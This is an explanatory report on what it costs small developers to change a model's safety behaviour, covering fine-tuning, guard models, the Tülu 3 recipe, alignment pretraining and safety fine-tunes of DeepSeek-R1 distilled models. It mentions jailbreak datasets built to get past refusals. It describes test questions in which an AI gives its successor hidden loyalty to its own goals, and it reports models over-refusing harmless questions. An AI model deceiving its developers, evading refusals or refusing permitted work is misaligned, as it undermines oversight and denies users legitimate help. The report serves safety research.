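# Fine-tuning and retraining costs as a barrier to AI safety for small developers

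## What it costs to change a model's safety behaviour

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Developers can make a model safer in two broad ways. They can train it further, which changes the weights, so that it refuses some requests it used to answer or handles them differently. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and add a safeguard around the model, such as a filter on its inputs and outputs. The largest laboratories do both. Many smaller organisations build on models that somebody else trained, and if they can't afford either method, they will either fail to meet a new safety rule or be forced out of the market.

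Suppose a ten-person company runs a homework-help chatbot on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Open-weight means that anyone can download, run and alter the model's parameters, also called weights. The company is a downstream developer because it did not train the model. Under a new rule, when a user seems to be under 18, the chatbot must not play along with romantic role-play and must answer talk of self-harm in a prescribed way. The model sometimes gets both wrong.

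The easiest way to change a model's safety behaviour is to write the rule into the prompt, the text that the company places ahead of every conversation. This takes an afternoon. The model will probably follow the rule most of the time, but it may stop following it in a long conversation or when a user keeps pushing. The company won't know how often this happens until it tests the model.

The company can go further by fine-tuning the existing model, which means training it on a small, chosen dataset. Here the dataset is conversations with teenagers, paired with the answers the company wants. Fine-tuning meant to change how a model handles harmful or sensitive requests is called safety fine-tuning.

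The company could also redo more of the model's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Much of that stage relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic sequence. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they optimise the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Lambert says this costs far more than simple instruction fine-tuning. Pretraining, which comes before post-training and is usually the largest stage, trains the model on a very large body of text.

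The company can also add a wrapper, a safeguard that acts while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The prompt is technically a wrapper too, though a weak one. A common type of wrapper is the guard model, a separate model that classifies each input or output as allowed or not. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) argue for guards partly because of cost. They consider it expensive to address a new safety concern with RLHF, or with a simpler relative called direct preference optimisation, because the model has to be retrained. They add that what counts as an unsafe prompt varies with region, law and organisation, which is the problem this company faces. But their argument gives no figure for the cost of retraining, and "expensive" can mean several different things.

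### Five kinds of cost

Compute is the cost people usually have in mind. It is measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. For the homework company's fine-tune, compute is by far the smallest cost.

Data and labels cost more. Somebody has to write or collect the example conversations and decide what a good answer to each would be. Suppose the company wants 1,000 examples and a person who knows something about adolescents spends ten minutes on each. That is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, or roughly $8,300 at $50 an hour. Both inputs are guesses, but halving them changes little. A language model can do some of this work for much less. Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark the words that made each prompt in their training data safe or unsafe, and its labels compared well with human judgement. Such automation could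 save the company most of the month, though someone would still have to decide what the chatbot should tell a fourteen-year-old.

Staff are another cost. According to Lambert, training language models often takes teams of tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and compute. Our company is attempting something much smaller, but it still needs someone who can tell a disappointing result from a broken setup. Lambert says a fall of 10 to 20 points on benchmarks that training normally hardly moves is a sign of a badly broken setup, and that people develop a sense of which benchmarks those are by evaluating many models. The company's one engineer probably doesn't have that experience.

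Developers have to check at least three things: whether the model now follows the rule, whether it has started to refuse harmless requests, such as a student's question about *Romeo and Juliet* (over-refusal), and whether it has become worse at homework, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. The last is difficult to check because scores vary from run to run. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ran 14 models three times each on a set of benchmarks. Lambert reproduces their results, which show a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broader knowledge test.

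Those numbers determine how much testing the company has to pay for. If one run of a benchmark has standard deviation σ, and the company runs the old and the new model n times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a real drop of Δ points at two standard errors, the company needs n ≈ 8σ²/Δ². For a one-point drop, that means 18 runs of each model on GPQA but only one of each on MMLU. This counts only the noise from testing, and training the same model twice with different random seeds also gives different results.

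Finally, changing a model's behaviour takes time. Olmo 3's developers spent 36 hours on one stage of training for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then about 12 more on evaluating, merging and confirming the results. Their first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. To get the improved version, 3.1, they ran the best of those runs for another 21 days, which Lambert remarks added more in time than in total compute. A company with a compliance date may have to switch off its chatbot for teenagers during a three-week delay that a laboratory could schedule around.

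### Who gets to spread the cost

Nearly all of this is fixed cost. The company pays it once per change, whether it serves a hundred people or a hundred million. A wrapper has fixed costs as well, since someone must choose it, adjust it and test it, but it also brings a cost on every request, for as long as the product runs. If F is the fixed cost, N the number of requests over the life of the change and c the added cost per request, then

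average cost per request = F/N + c.

Suppose the fine-tune costs $20,000, including staff time, and the company handles 100,000 requests a day. Spread over a year, the change costs about a twentieth of a cent per request. For a provider handling a billion requests a day, the same $20,000 would be negligible, because the cost per request would be ten thousand times lower. That provider would have to spend $200 million on the change to match the small company's cost per request.

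A company pays the fixed cost again each time it adds a rule or changes its base model, because both require new examples and another round of tests. Fine-tuned weights are specific to the model they came from, so a company that moves to next year's open-weight release has to start again. A guard model is separate from the base model, so the company can keep using it after the switch, though it should test the new pairing.

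### The arithmetic of a small fine-tune

There is a standard estimate for training compute. It counts FLOP, single arithmetic operations:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

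For the homework company, 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, run through five times, come to 5 million tokens. Multiplying that by 6 and by the model's 8 billion parameters gives 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, peaks at a little under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that training normally uses. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for real training, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job takes 600 seconds.

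Ten minutes on an H100 costs well under a dollar. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price at $2.95 per GPU-hour on 28 November, so the fine-tune would cost 49 cents. Small buyers may pay more. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a $2.74 index of completed rentals, which gives large deals more weight, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. The gap only hints at a higher price for small buyers, because the two measures use different data. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, the fine-tune would cost 75 cents.

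Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates (the size of each training step) on a new base model, then repeating the best settings with several seeds. He estimates that developing a whole recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs. A hundred times 49 cents is $49, so if retraining is costly at this scale, the main expense must be something other than compute.

The cost of compute becomes a barrier as training becomes more extensive. Pretraining the same 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, for example, would take three million times as much arithmetic, or about 500,000 GPU-hours and $1.5 million. The 21 extra days of training for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs, or 113,000 GPU-hours. That comes to $333,000 at $2.95 an hour and $508,000 at Nebius's rate. Rental prices matter a great deal to a developer with a bill that size, but the homework company needn't worry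 about them.

The same method gives the cost of running a guard model. Reading a token takes only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a guard of 8 billion parameters that reads 1,000 tokens per request needs 0.04 seconds on a well-utilised H100, or about 0.003 cents. If we count only this cost and not the guard's set-up, the $20,000 fine-tune pays for itself after about 610 million requests. The provider with a billion requests a day reaches that number in 15 hours, and the homework company in almost 17 years.

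That comparison slightly understates the guard's cost because it assumes a GPU that is always busy. With 100,000 requests a day, the GPU would work for 67 minutes and idle for the other 23 hours. If the company rents an H100 around the clock just for the guard, it pays $71 a day, and the fine-tune breaks even in about nine months. So a cost that a large operator pays per request can become nearly fixed for a small one. A smaller guard can lower the cost (those that Islam and Surdeanu compare have 22 million to 8 billion parameters), and a guard's relative cost depends on the size of the model it protects.

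GPU rental prices have also risen. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that they moved in the opposite direction to token prices during the year. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, while customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper processors, the H100's generation, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Kress has a commercial interest in selling the processors, and an average over all AI services is weak evidence of the price of any one guard. Still, if guard services have followed the general trend, a small company may now do better to buy its filtering by the token than to rent the hardware for it.

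### Memory runs out first

There is a catch in the ten-minute figure. The job, done the ordinary way, does not fit on the H100.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, usually with the Adam optimiser, which needs extra memory to compute the updates. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which it should change), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 each for two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for 8 billion parameters. An H100 has 80 GB, so two would be enough, with some room for activations, the intermediate results that also take up memory during training.

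At 8 billion parameters this is a nuisance. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB, which means 200 GPUs of 80 GB. The arithmetic for the company's 1,000 examples would still be modest, about 21 GPU-hours or $61, and the 200 GPUs would finish it in some six minutes. But the company has to get hold of 200 processors at the same moment, on a network fast enough for them to work as one machine, and employ someone who can run training across them. (Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. That cuts the arithmetic further and does nothing for the memory, which must hold all of them.)

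LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this memory use. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A typical weight matrix in a model of this size might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA instead expresses the change as the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Only the added weights need gradients, higher-precision copies and running averages, so the frozen weights take 2 bytes each instead of 16.

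QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights, typically to 4 bits (half a byte) each. The computer expands them piece by piece as it uses them in calculations. This takes some time and loses a little precision. If the added weights equal half a percent of the model, the memory required, excluding activations, is as follows.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | 80 GB GPUs for the trillion |
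|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 128 GB | 16,000 GB | 200 |
| LoRA | 17 GB | 2,080 GB | 26 |
| QLoRA | 5 GB | 580 GB | 8 |

LoRA reduces computation much less. Training still runs every token forwards and backwards through the whole frozen model and skips only calculating updates to the frozen weights, so the 6 in the formula drops to about 4.

The homework company can therefore run its fine-tune on a card with 24 or 48 GB of memory instead of an H100. On 3 December 2026, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed single cards of that class at roughly $0.16 to $0.53 an hour. Its cheapest offers should be treated with some caution, because the site earns commission from the sellers and also listed an H200, a newer and larger relative of the H100, at $0.50 an hour, 86% below the median. But even if the smaller card costs $0.53 an hour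 and takes ten times as long as an H100, the fine-tune would cost $0.88.

For a trillion-parameter model, QLoRA reduces the hardware needed from a cluster to a single eight-GPU server, with little memory to spare. The server costs about $24 an hour at the November price. A ten-person company can afford that for a day, but it is less clear whether it has anyone who could make the run work. With either LoRA or QLoRA, someone would still have to write the examples and test the result.

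The best way to help small developers depends on which of these costs prevents them from changing a model's safety behaviour. Free GPU time would help a company that can't fit a model into memory, but it would do almost nothing for one that has no way of telling whether its chatbot is now safe for a fourteen-year-old.

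## Full retraining: the Tülu 3 recipe and alignment pretraining

The homework company's 49-cent fine-tune adds a thousand examples to someone else's finished assistant. The company could instead redo all the post-training from the underlying pretrained model, with its own rule included. Until late 2024, outsiders had little to copy: as of that November, none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, came with its post-training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, then provided a complete recipe, including the data, the code, the training settings, the tests and the weights after each stage. The recipe starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The 70B Tülu 3 model averaged 76.2 on the paper's benchmarks, against 74.1 for Meta's own assistant built on the same base and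 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

The team began by collecting prompts and checking them against the benchmarks, so that the model would not train on its own exam. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, here to 939,344 prompts. After that they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ for the probability it gave before this stage began. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, training maximises

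log σ( (β/|c|) · log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − (β/|r|) · log(p(r)/p₀(r)) )

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, |c| and |r| are the answers' lengths in tokens, and β is a constant that the team set to 5. The expression grows as the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO saves compute because it needs no separate model to score answers and the model generates no new text during training.

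The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempted maths problems and followed instructions that a program could check, such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", and was rewarded only when its answer passed the check.

### What the safety data did

About 12% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts (110,983) concern safety, and they come from three collections. CoCoNot covers requests that an assistant shouldn't simply go along with, including ones that are dangerous, incomplete or unanswerable, or that treat the model as a person. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain both harmless requests and harmful ones, some of which are disguised to get past a model's refusals. Lambert and colleagues found that contrasting examples, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal.

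They then trained the 8B model again without the three safety collections. Its average score on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The other eleven benchmarks averaged 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so there was no sign of a safety tax. The small gain is weak evidence of an improvement, because it compares only two runs, and five runs of the unchanged recipe with different random seeds ranged over 0.3 points. A small developer can apparently add a block of safety examples without rebalancing the rest of the training data.

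But the 93.1, which later fell, probably overstates the model's safety. The team held out unseen tests for every skill except safety, so they chose their data while looking at the same safety benchmarks they report.

| Safety score after | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

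The final 8B and 70B models still beat Meta's assistants by ten points or more, and the 405B model ties with Meta's. Most of the loss came during DPO, plausibly because GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that judged most of the preference pairs, rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. A developer who retrains therefore has to test safety again after every stage, including those that have nothing to do with safety.

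The team released the weights from each stage, so a downstream developer can also use a model from an earlier stage. The homework company could take the 8B model from after supervised fine-tuning and gain almost eight points on safety, but it would lose eleven points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, which is a bad trade-off for a homework chatbot.

### One run and a whole recipe

Lambert and colleagues report the hardware and hours for their final runs. The costs in the table are based on those figures and the November rate of $2.95 per GPU-hour. They exclude the reinforcement learning stage and data generation.

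| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 192 GPU-hours | 80 GPU-hours | 272 GPU-hours | $802 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 3,200 GPU-hours | 1,216 GPU-hours | 4,416 GPU-hours | $13,027 |

A ten-person company can afford $802, and it could very likely find $13,000 if a new rule threatened its product. But people who build these models are also right when they say post-training costs millions.

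Their figure includes finding the recipe. Lambert writes that the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters before it had its final model. A thousand runs as large as the supervised fine-tuning of the 8B model would take 192,000 GPU-hours, or $566,000 before salaries. That is about 41 times what the two final models in the table used together, which is within Lambert's range of 10 to 100 times. This is a rough check, because many of the real experiments were smaller.

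Most of that money goes on finding out what doesn't work. The team compared eleven ways of running the preference stage on an early version of the model, which had an average score of 55.7. Only two improved it. The best raised the score to 57.3, while another that used the same algorithm with different settings lowered it to 46.8. A company that had paid for a single run with reasonable-looking settings would probably have made its model worse, and without good tests it might not have noticed.

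Some failures are harder to see. The team's models lagged behind others trained on different software, and they traced most of the gap to how a popular library averaged errors. Suppose a batch holds two answers with total errors l₁ and l₂ and lengths n₁ and n₂. Processed together, they give a loss of

(l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

and every token counts equally. If the software processes the answers one at a time to save memory and then averages, the loss becomes

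(l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂) / 2

and every answer counts equally. With a 10-token refusal and a 1,000-token essay, each token of the refusal now weighs a hundred times as much as each token of the essay. Refusals tend to be short, so a developer with a small GPU could change how strongly a model learns to refuse without touching the data. Lambert and colleagues switched to summing the errors, which removes the problem.

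Someone who copies the recipe gets all of this for free. They also get data whose licences the team traced by hand, work that a ten-person company has no lawyer to do. The team left out ShareGPT, a popular set of chat logs, because the users who shared those chats had never agreed to their use in training.

Copying the settings works less well once the company changes the recipe. For the 70B model, the team tried the same two learning rates on two mixes of preference data. The higher rate scored 1.6 points better than the lower one on one mix and 3.2 points worse on the other. Adding a thousand examples to a mix of 939,344 is unlikely to change which settings work best, but a company that replaces a large part of the data or moves to a new base model should expect to pay for some tuning itself.

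Recipes have also become more expensive to follow. The 36-hour stage in training Olmo 3's reasoning model was supervised fine-tuning. According to the account Lambert quotes, the developers tried four learning rates at once, on 256 GPUs each. That is 36,864 GPU-hours, or $109,000, for one stage of a model less than half the size of Tülu 3 70B, and the reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 cost another three times that amount. Reasoning models train on much longer answers, so a small developer who wants a current model can't assume that 2024 prices still hold.

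### Paying for preferences

RLHF in its original form needs people to compare answers, which can cost far more than the GPUs. The final preference mix for Tülu 3 8B has 271,409 pairs. If a person spent two minutes on each, the work would take 9,047 hours, or between four and five years for one full-time employee. At $20 an hour, it would cost about $181,000, more than 200 times the GPU bill in the table.

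The Tülu 3 team mostly avoided this by using GPT-4o as the judge. To test whether the choice of judge mattered, they also trained models on 10,000 prompts judged by five different models. The average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3, and the lowest came from using Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download. So for general quality, a small developer can replace the $181,000 with a modest computing bill. But the test didn't measure whether any of the five models can judge how to answer a fourteen-year-old who mentions self-harm. For that, the homework company needs someone qualified to decide what a good answer is before the judging starts, and preferably to check a sample of the judgements afterwards.

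Comparisons may be the wrong data to buy for safety training. In Safe RLHF, one model scores answers for helpfulness and another, the cost model, scores them for harm. Training then looks for the most helpful behaviour that keeps average harm under a threshold. The cost model learns partly from comparisons between pairs of answers, which must mark one answer as more harmful even when both are harmless. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the reply says that this is impossible without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model gave that reply a harm score of 0.80.

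The group, most of them at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, trained a replacement on safe-or-unsafe labels. They updated only the last six layers of Llama 2 7B and added a small classifier on top. The replacement gave the locksmith reply a score of 0.05 and agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the assistant the group trained with it in roughly 60% of comparisons. These results call for some caution because the group built its own evaluation set. Still, yes-or-no labels are useful on a small budget because each one requires reading only one answer, and they may teach the model more about safety.

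"Certifiable" promises less than it seems to. The method maximises

helpfulness − λ × (average harm above the threshold)

with a fixed penalty λ. Suppose helpfulness scores lie within a range of width R. A model that breaches the threshold by v pays a penalty of λv, and it can gain at most R in helpfulness over a model that complies. At the optimum, therefore, v can be no larger than R/λ, and a large enough λ makes the breach as small as one likes. This holds for the average answer, as the cost model scores it, provided training finds the optimum. A single answer can still be harmful, and in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and don't calculate R.

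Methods of this kind also need more memory than the fine-tunes priced so far. Training the 7B model takes 112 GB, and the computer also has to run the reward model, the cost model and a frozen copy of the original, at 14 GB each. The total is 154 GB before activations, and the usual reinforcement learning algorithm also trains another model to predict rewards. LoRA would reduce the total, but the developer would still need an engineer who can keep several models running together.

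### Changing what a model learns about AI

All of this leaves pretraining unchanged, and some researchers think pretraining is part of the problem. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. A model trained on this text and then told to act as an AI assistant might behave like those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI.

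The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better-quality, longer documents in a stage called midtraining. One model got the ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI by replacing 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Two more got the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as mock news stories, research papers and textbook chapters. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behave badly, and the other's described AI systems that behave well.

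To measure the effect, the researchers used 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the goals its developers specified or a hidden loyalty to the model's own goals. The "misaligned" option is the one that would help an AI pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option. The last column shows results on the 2,671 covered questions after all the models had the same post-training, with a prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

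| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even on questions the documents had not covered. The advantage also survived post-training, perhaps partly because the safety prompts used in that stage deal with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly at all with an AI that deceives its developers. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the fact that post-training sometimes made their best models slightly worse. The prompts came from Olmo 3 and are almost the same three collections that Tülu 3 used, so a developer who copies either recipe also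 gets safety data focused on misuse.

The model in the third row of the table, which was trained on extra examples of bad behaviour, started out worst, yet after post-training it picked the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They could afford only one run of each model, so chance may also have contributed.

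The alignment pretraining results also include OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open-weight model with no documents about well-behaved AI added on purpose. It picked the misaligned option 7.7% of the time under the same prompt, compared with 9% for the specially trained model. OLMo 2 had different training data and post-training, so this does not refute the experiment's finding that the documents matter when everything else stays equal. But it suggests that a small developer might get a similar score by downloading a better model.

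### What $35,000 buys

Training one of these models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, including post-training. Tice and colleagues assume a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour, which comes to $35,000 per model; at $2.95 it would be $59,000. Either sum is low for pretraining a language model, and many small companies could afford it.

But the model isn't good enough to sell as a homework chatbot. The version with good examples throughout scored 30% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while Olmo 3 7B scored 86%. The researchers kept the cost down by training on 550 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 15 trillion behind the earlier $1.5 million estimate. The price excludes writing almost 15 million synthetic documents and training the other models needed for comparison. The researchers relied on donated time on a supercomputer in Bristol.

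They also tried two cheaper variants. One added the synthetic documents only during midtraining. The other took a model that had finished midtraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. In proportion to the full run, midtraining would take about 1,800 GPU-hours and the short continuation about 36, or $107 at $2.95 an hour.

| When the good examples came in | Before post-training | After, with no system prompt | After, with the "harmless" prompt | Average capability score |
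|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% | 49 |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% | 45 |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% | 47 |
| Short continued run | 1% | 15% | 9% | 47 |

The $107 variant did nearly as well as the full treatment. Midtraining alone did worse after post-training, achieving only about half of the full improvement when there was no system prompt. Nobody has a good explanation for why shorter, later training should hold up better, and Tice and colleagues say the same of the training dynamics in general.

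They describe the safety tax as minimal, at 2 to 4 points on average over seven benchmarks, but some drops were much larger. The model with good examples throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests of science and everyday reasoning, and both cheaper variants lost 6 on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. With one run per model, it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. A company that sells homework help would want to find out before releasing a product.

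The continued run has other limits. It needs a model from before post-training, and some developers release only the finished assistant. After the run, the company has to repeat post-training, which at Tülu 3 prices costs more than the run itself. The documents also have to cover specific high-stakes decisions. When the researchers used stories with kindly AI characters instead, the improvement mostly disappeared. The good examples also didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. All of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, because a 6.9B model can't carry out a long deception, so they don't show what a more capable model would do.

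### What only the original developer can do

The homework company's rule concerns behaviour, and nothing here suggests that changing behaviour requires a new pretraining run. If the company can download a base model and copy a recipe, it can redo post-training for hundreds or thousands of dollars of compute, plus the month of writing examples and the testing. Even changing how the model expects an AI to act seems possible with a short run of continued pretraining.

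Rules about what a model must not know are different, because only the original developer is in a position to remove documents before the model learns from them. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work in which rigorous filtering of pretraining data left models deeply ignorant of chosen technical subjects. A downstream developer can train a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Downstream developers also usually can't comply with rules about where the pretraining data came from, because they have no record of it. A company that rents a closed model through an API depends on the provider for any change to the weights.

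The original developer's costs depend heavily on timing. Adding 1% of documents about well-behaved AI to an already planned pretraining run would add about 1% to the compute cost, or $350 for a model like those of Tice and colleagues. Filtering the data is also cheap at that stage. If a rule about training data is introduced a month after the run finishes, the developer has to pay for the entire run again or wait for the next model, and every company that builds on the old model has to wait too.

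## Cheap safety fine-tuning: the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

Small developers can sometimes fix a model themselves instead of waiting for its original developer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. R1 is too large for most small organisations to run, so DeepSeek also released distilled versions, made by fine-tuning smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama families on R1's chains of thought and answers. These distilled models were good at maths and code, but they answered many requests they should have refused. Within months, university groups had greatly reduced the problem with training runs that cost a few dollars at most.

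*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with 1,033 harmful requests from four benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses and the average score on five tests of maths, science, general knowledge and code. The ordinary assistants are the versions that Alibaba and Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the table, STAR-1 refers to the paper's own safety fine-tune.

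| Model | Safety: ordinary assistant | Safety: distilled | Safety: after STAR-1 | Reasoning: distilled | Reasoning: after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 86.5 | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 88.0 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The distilled models seem to know which requests are harmful. In *R1-ACT*, Kim and colleagues at KAIST (2025) asked them to classify 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and they did about as well as ordinary assistants. The researchers then put an instruction before each request telling the model to decide whether it was harmful before responding. That instruction alone cut the 8B model's compliance with harmful requests from 83% to 51%. This probably explains why so little training is enough, since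 fine-tuning only has to get the model to use a judgement it can already make.

### The safety tax

Training a reasoning model on refusals, the obvious way to make it safer, can badly damage its reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another group had built from Qwen's ordinary 32B assistant. The training data was 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. Training took ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three maths and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary assistant had scored 40.8% before reasoning training, so the safety training erased more than the whole gain from that training.

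Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. They also tried SafeChain, an existing dataset with long, varied chains of thought. Accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

The refusal data seem to teach the model to cut its reasoning short. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the 7B distilled model on similar refusals, and its average time on three maths and science benchmarks fell from 1,529 seconds to 342. Every example in such a dataset rewards brief reasoning, and none contains a problem that needs more. The Tülu 3 team, which saw no safety tax, had mixed its safety examples with about seven times as many other prompts.

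### A thousand examples that give reasons

Wang and colleagues, most of them at UC Santa Cruz, kept the chain of thought but changed its content. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. The group wrote a policy for each category, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Given each request and the relevant policy, R1 wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results out of ten for safety, applying the right rules and sound reasoning. Of these, 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the group selected 1,000 of them, keeping a mix of categories and sources.

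Fine-tuning all the weights of the 8B model on these examples took 45 minutes on eight 24 GB A5000 cards. Those six GPU-hours would cost $3.18 at the top of December's price range for such cards. The choice of examples greatly affected safety. For the 7B model, training on the 1,000 best examples gave a safety score of 93.3, compared with 83.9 for 1,000 lower-scoring ones and 70.6 for all 40,000 examples in SafeChain. Training on the answers alone, without the chains of thought, gave a score of 79.2.

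R1-ACT uses shorter examples, 900 with harmful requests and 100 with harmless ones. Each chain of thought begins with a sentence restating the request, followed by one written by GPT-4o on whether the request is harmful. If it is, the chain ends with a stock line. Otherwise, it continues to a solution. Training the 8B model with QLoRA took 90 minutes on one 48 GB RTX A6000, which would cost about 80 cents. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 79.4% to 9.8%, and its average on maths and coding tests rose slightly, from 58.1 to 59.8. The 7B model's compliance fell from 79.1% to 17.1%, but its reasoning average also fell, from 72.6 to 69.5.

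Both methods make models refuse too many harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the 8B model answered 99.6% before R1-ACT and 88% after it. After the same training, the 7B model answered 70% and the 1.5B model 47%. The 7B model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem with STAR-1 and added to the training data up to 915 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Two of their models then answered 78.1% of such questions, up from 68.9%, but their safety score fell from 94.0 to 90.3.

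R1-ACT's hundred harmless examples had a larger effect. Adding them raised the share of harmful requests the 7B model complied with from 4.1% to 17.1%, and the share of harmless requests it answered from 22.4% to 69.6%. A developer can adjust this balance with almost no compute, provided that it tests both kinds of request.

### Training eight tokens

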